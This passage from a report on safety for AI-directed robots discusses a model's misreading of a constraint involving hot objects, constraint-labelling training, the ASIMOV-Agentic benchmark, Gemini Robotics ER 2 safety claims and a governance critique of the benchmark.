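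One failure involved a robot whose sensitive gripper must not touch anything hot from friction. The model had to point to the items that met this constraint in a picture that showed a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. It correctly identified the glowing section as hot from friction, but it misread the task as a search for forbidden objects and pointed to the glowing rope.

Jindal and colleagues trained a model to list every object in the picture, mark each one as satisfying or violating the constraint, and point only to objects that satisfy it. Trained on 200 examples, with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, it had the lowest violation rate of the models tested. Like the formal designs, the model labels every candidate before choosing one, and a person can read the labels afterwards. But the labels still depend on the model's interpretation of the picture.

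In July 2026 the company added a third version. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by passing commands to a separate program for movement. The benchmark measures whether the directing model refuses unsafe commands, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is close to what Bringsjord and colleagues wanted from a robot that cannot prove its action permissible. Parada gives no scores for the benchmark.

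Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model directing a humanoid robot stops it when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. They also report that the model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and competing models. These are the developer's own claims about its product. Stopping near people is a reasonable default in a warehouse, but a hospital robot that always did so could never help a patient.

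*ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper is promoting its own governance scheme to fill that gap, but the objection is fair. The hospital must decide whether the robot may enter bed 1's isolation area, and a high score on general safety questions does not settle that. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind currently tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and the first example it gives is healthcare.
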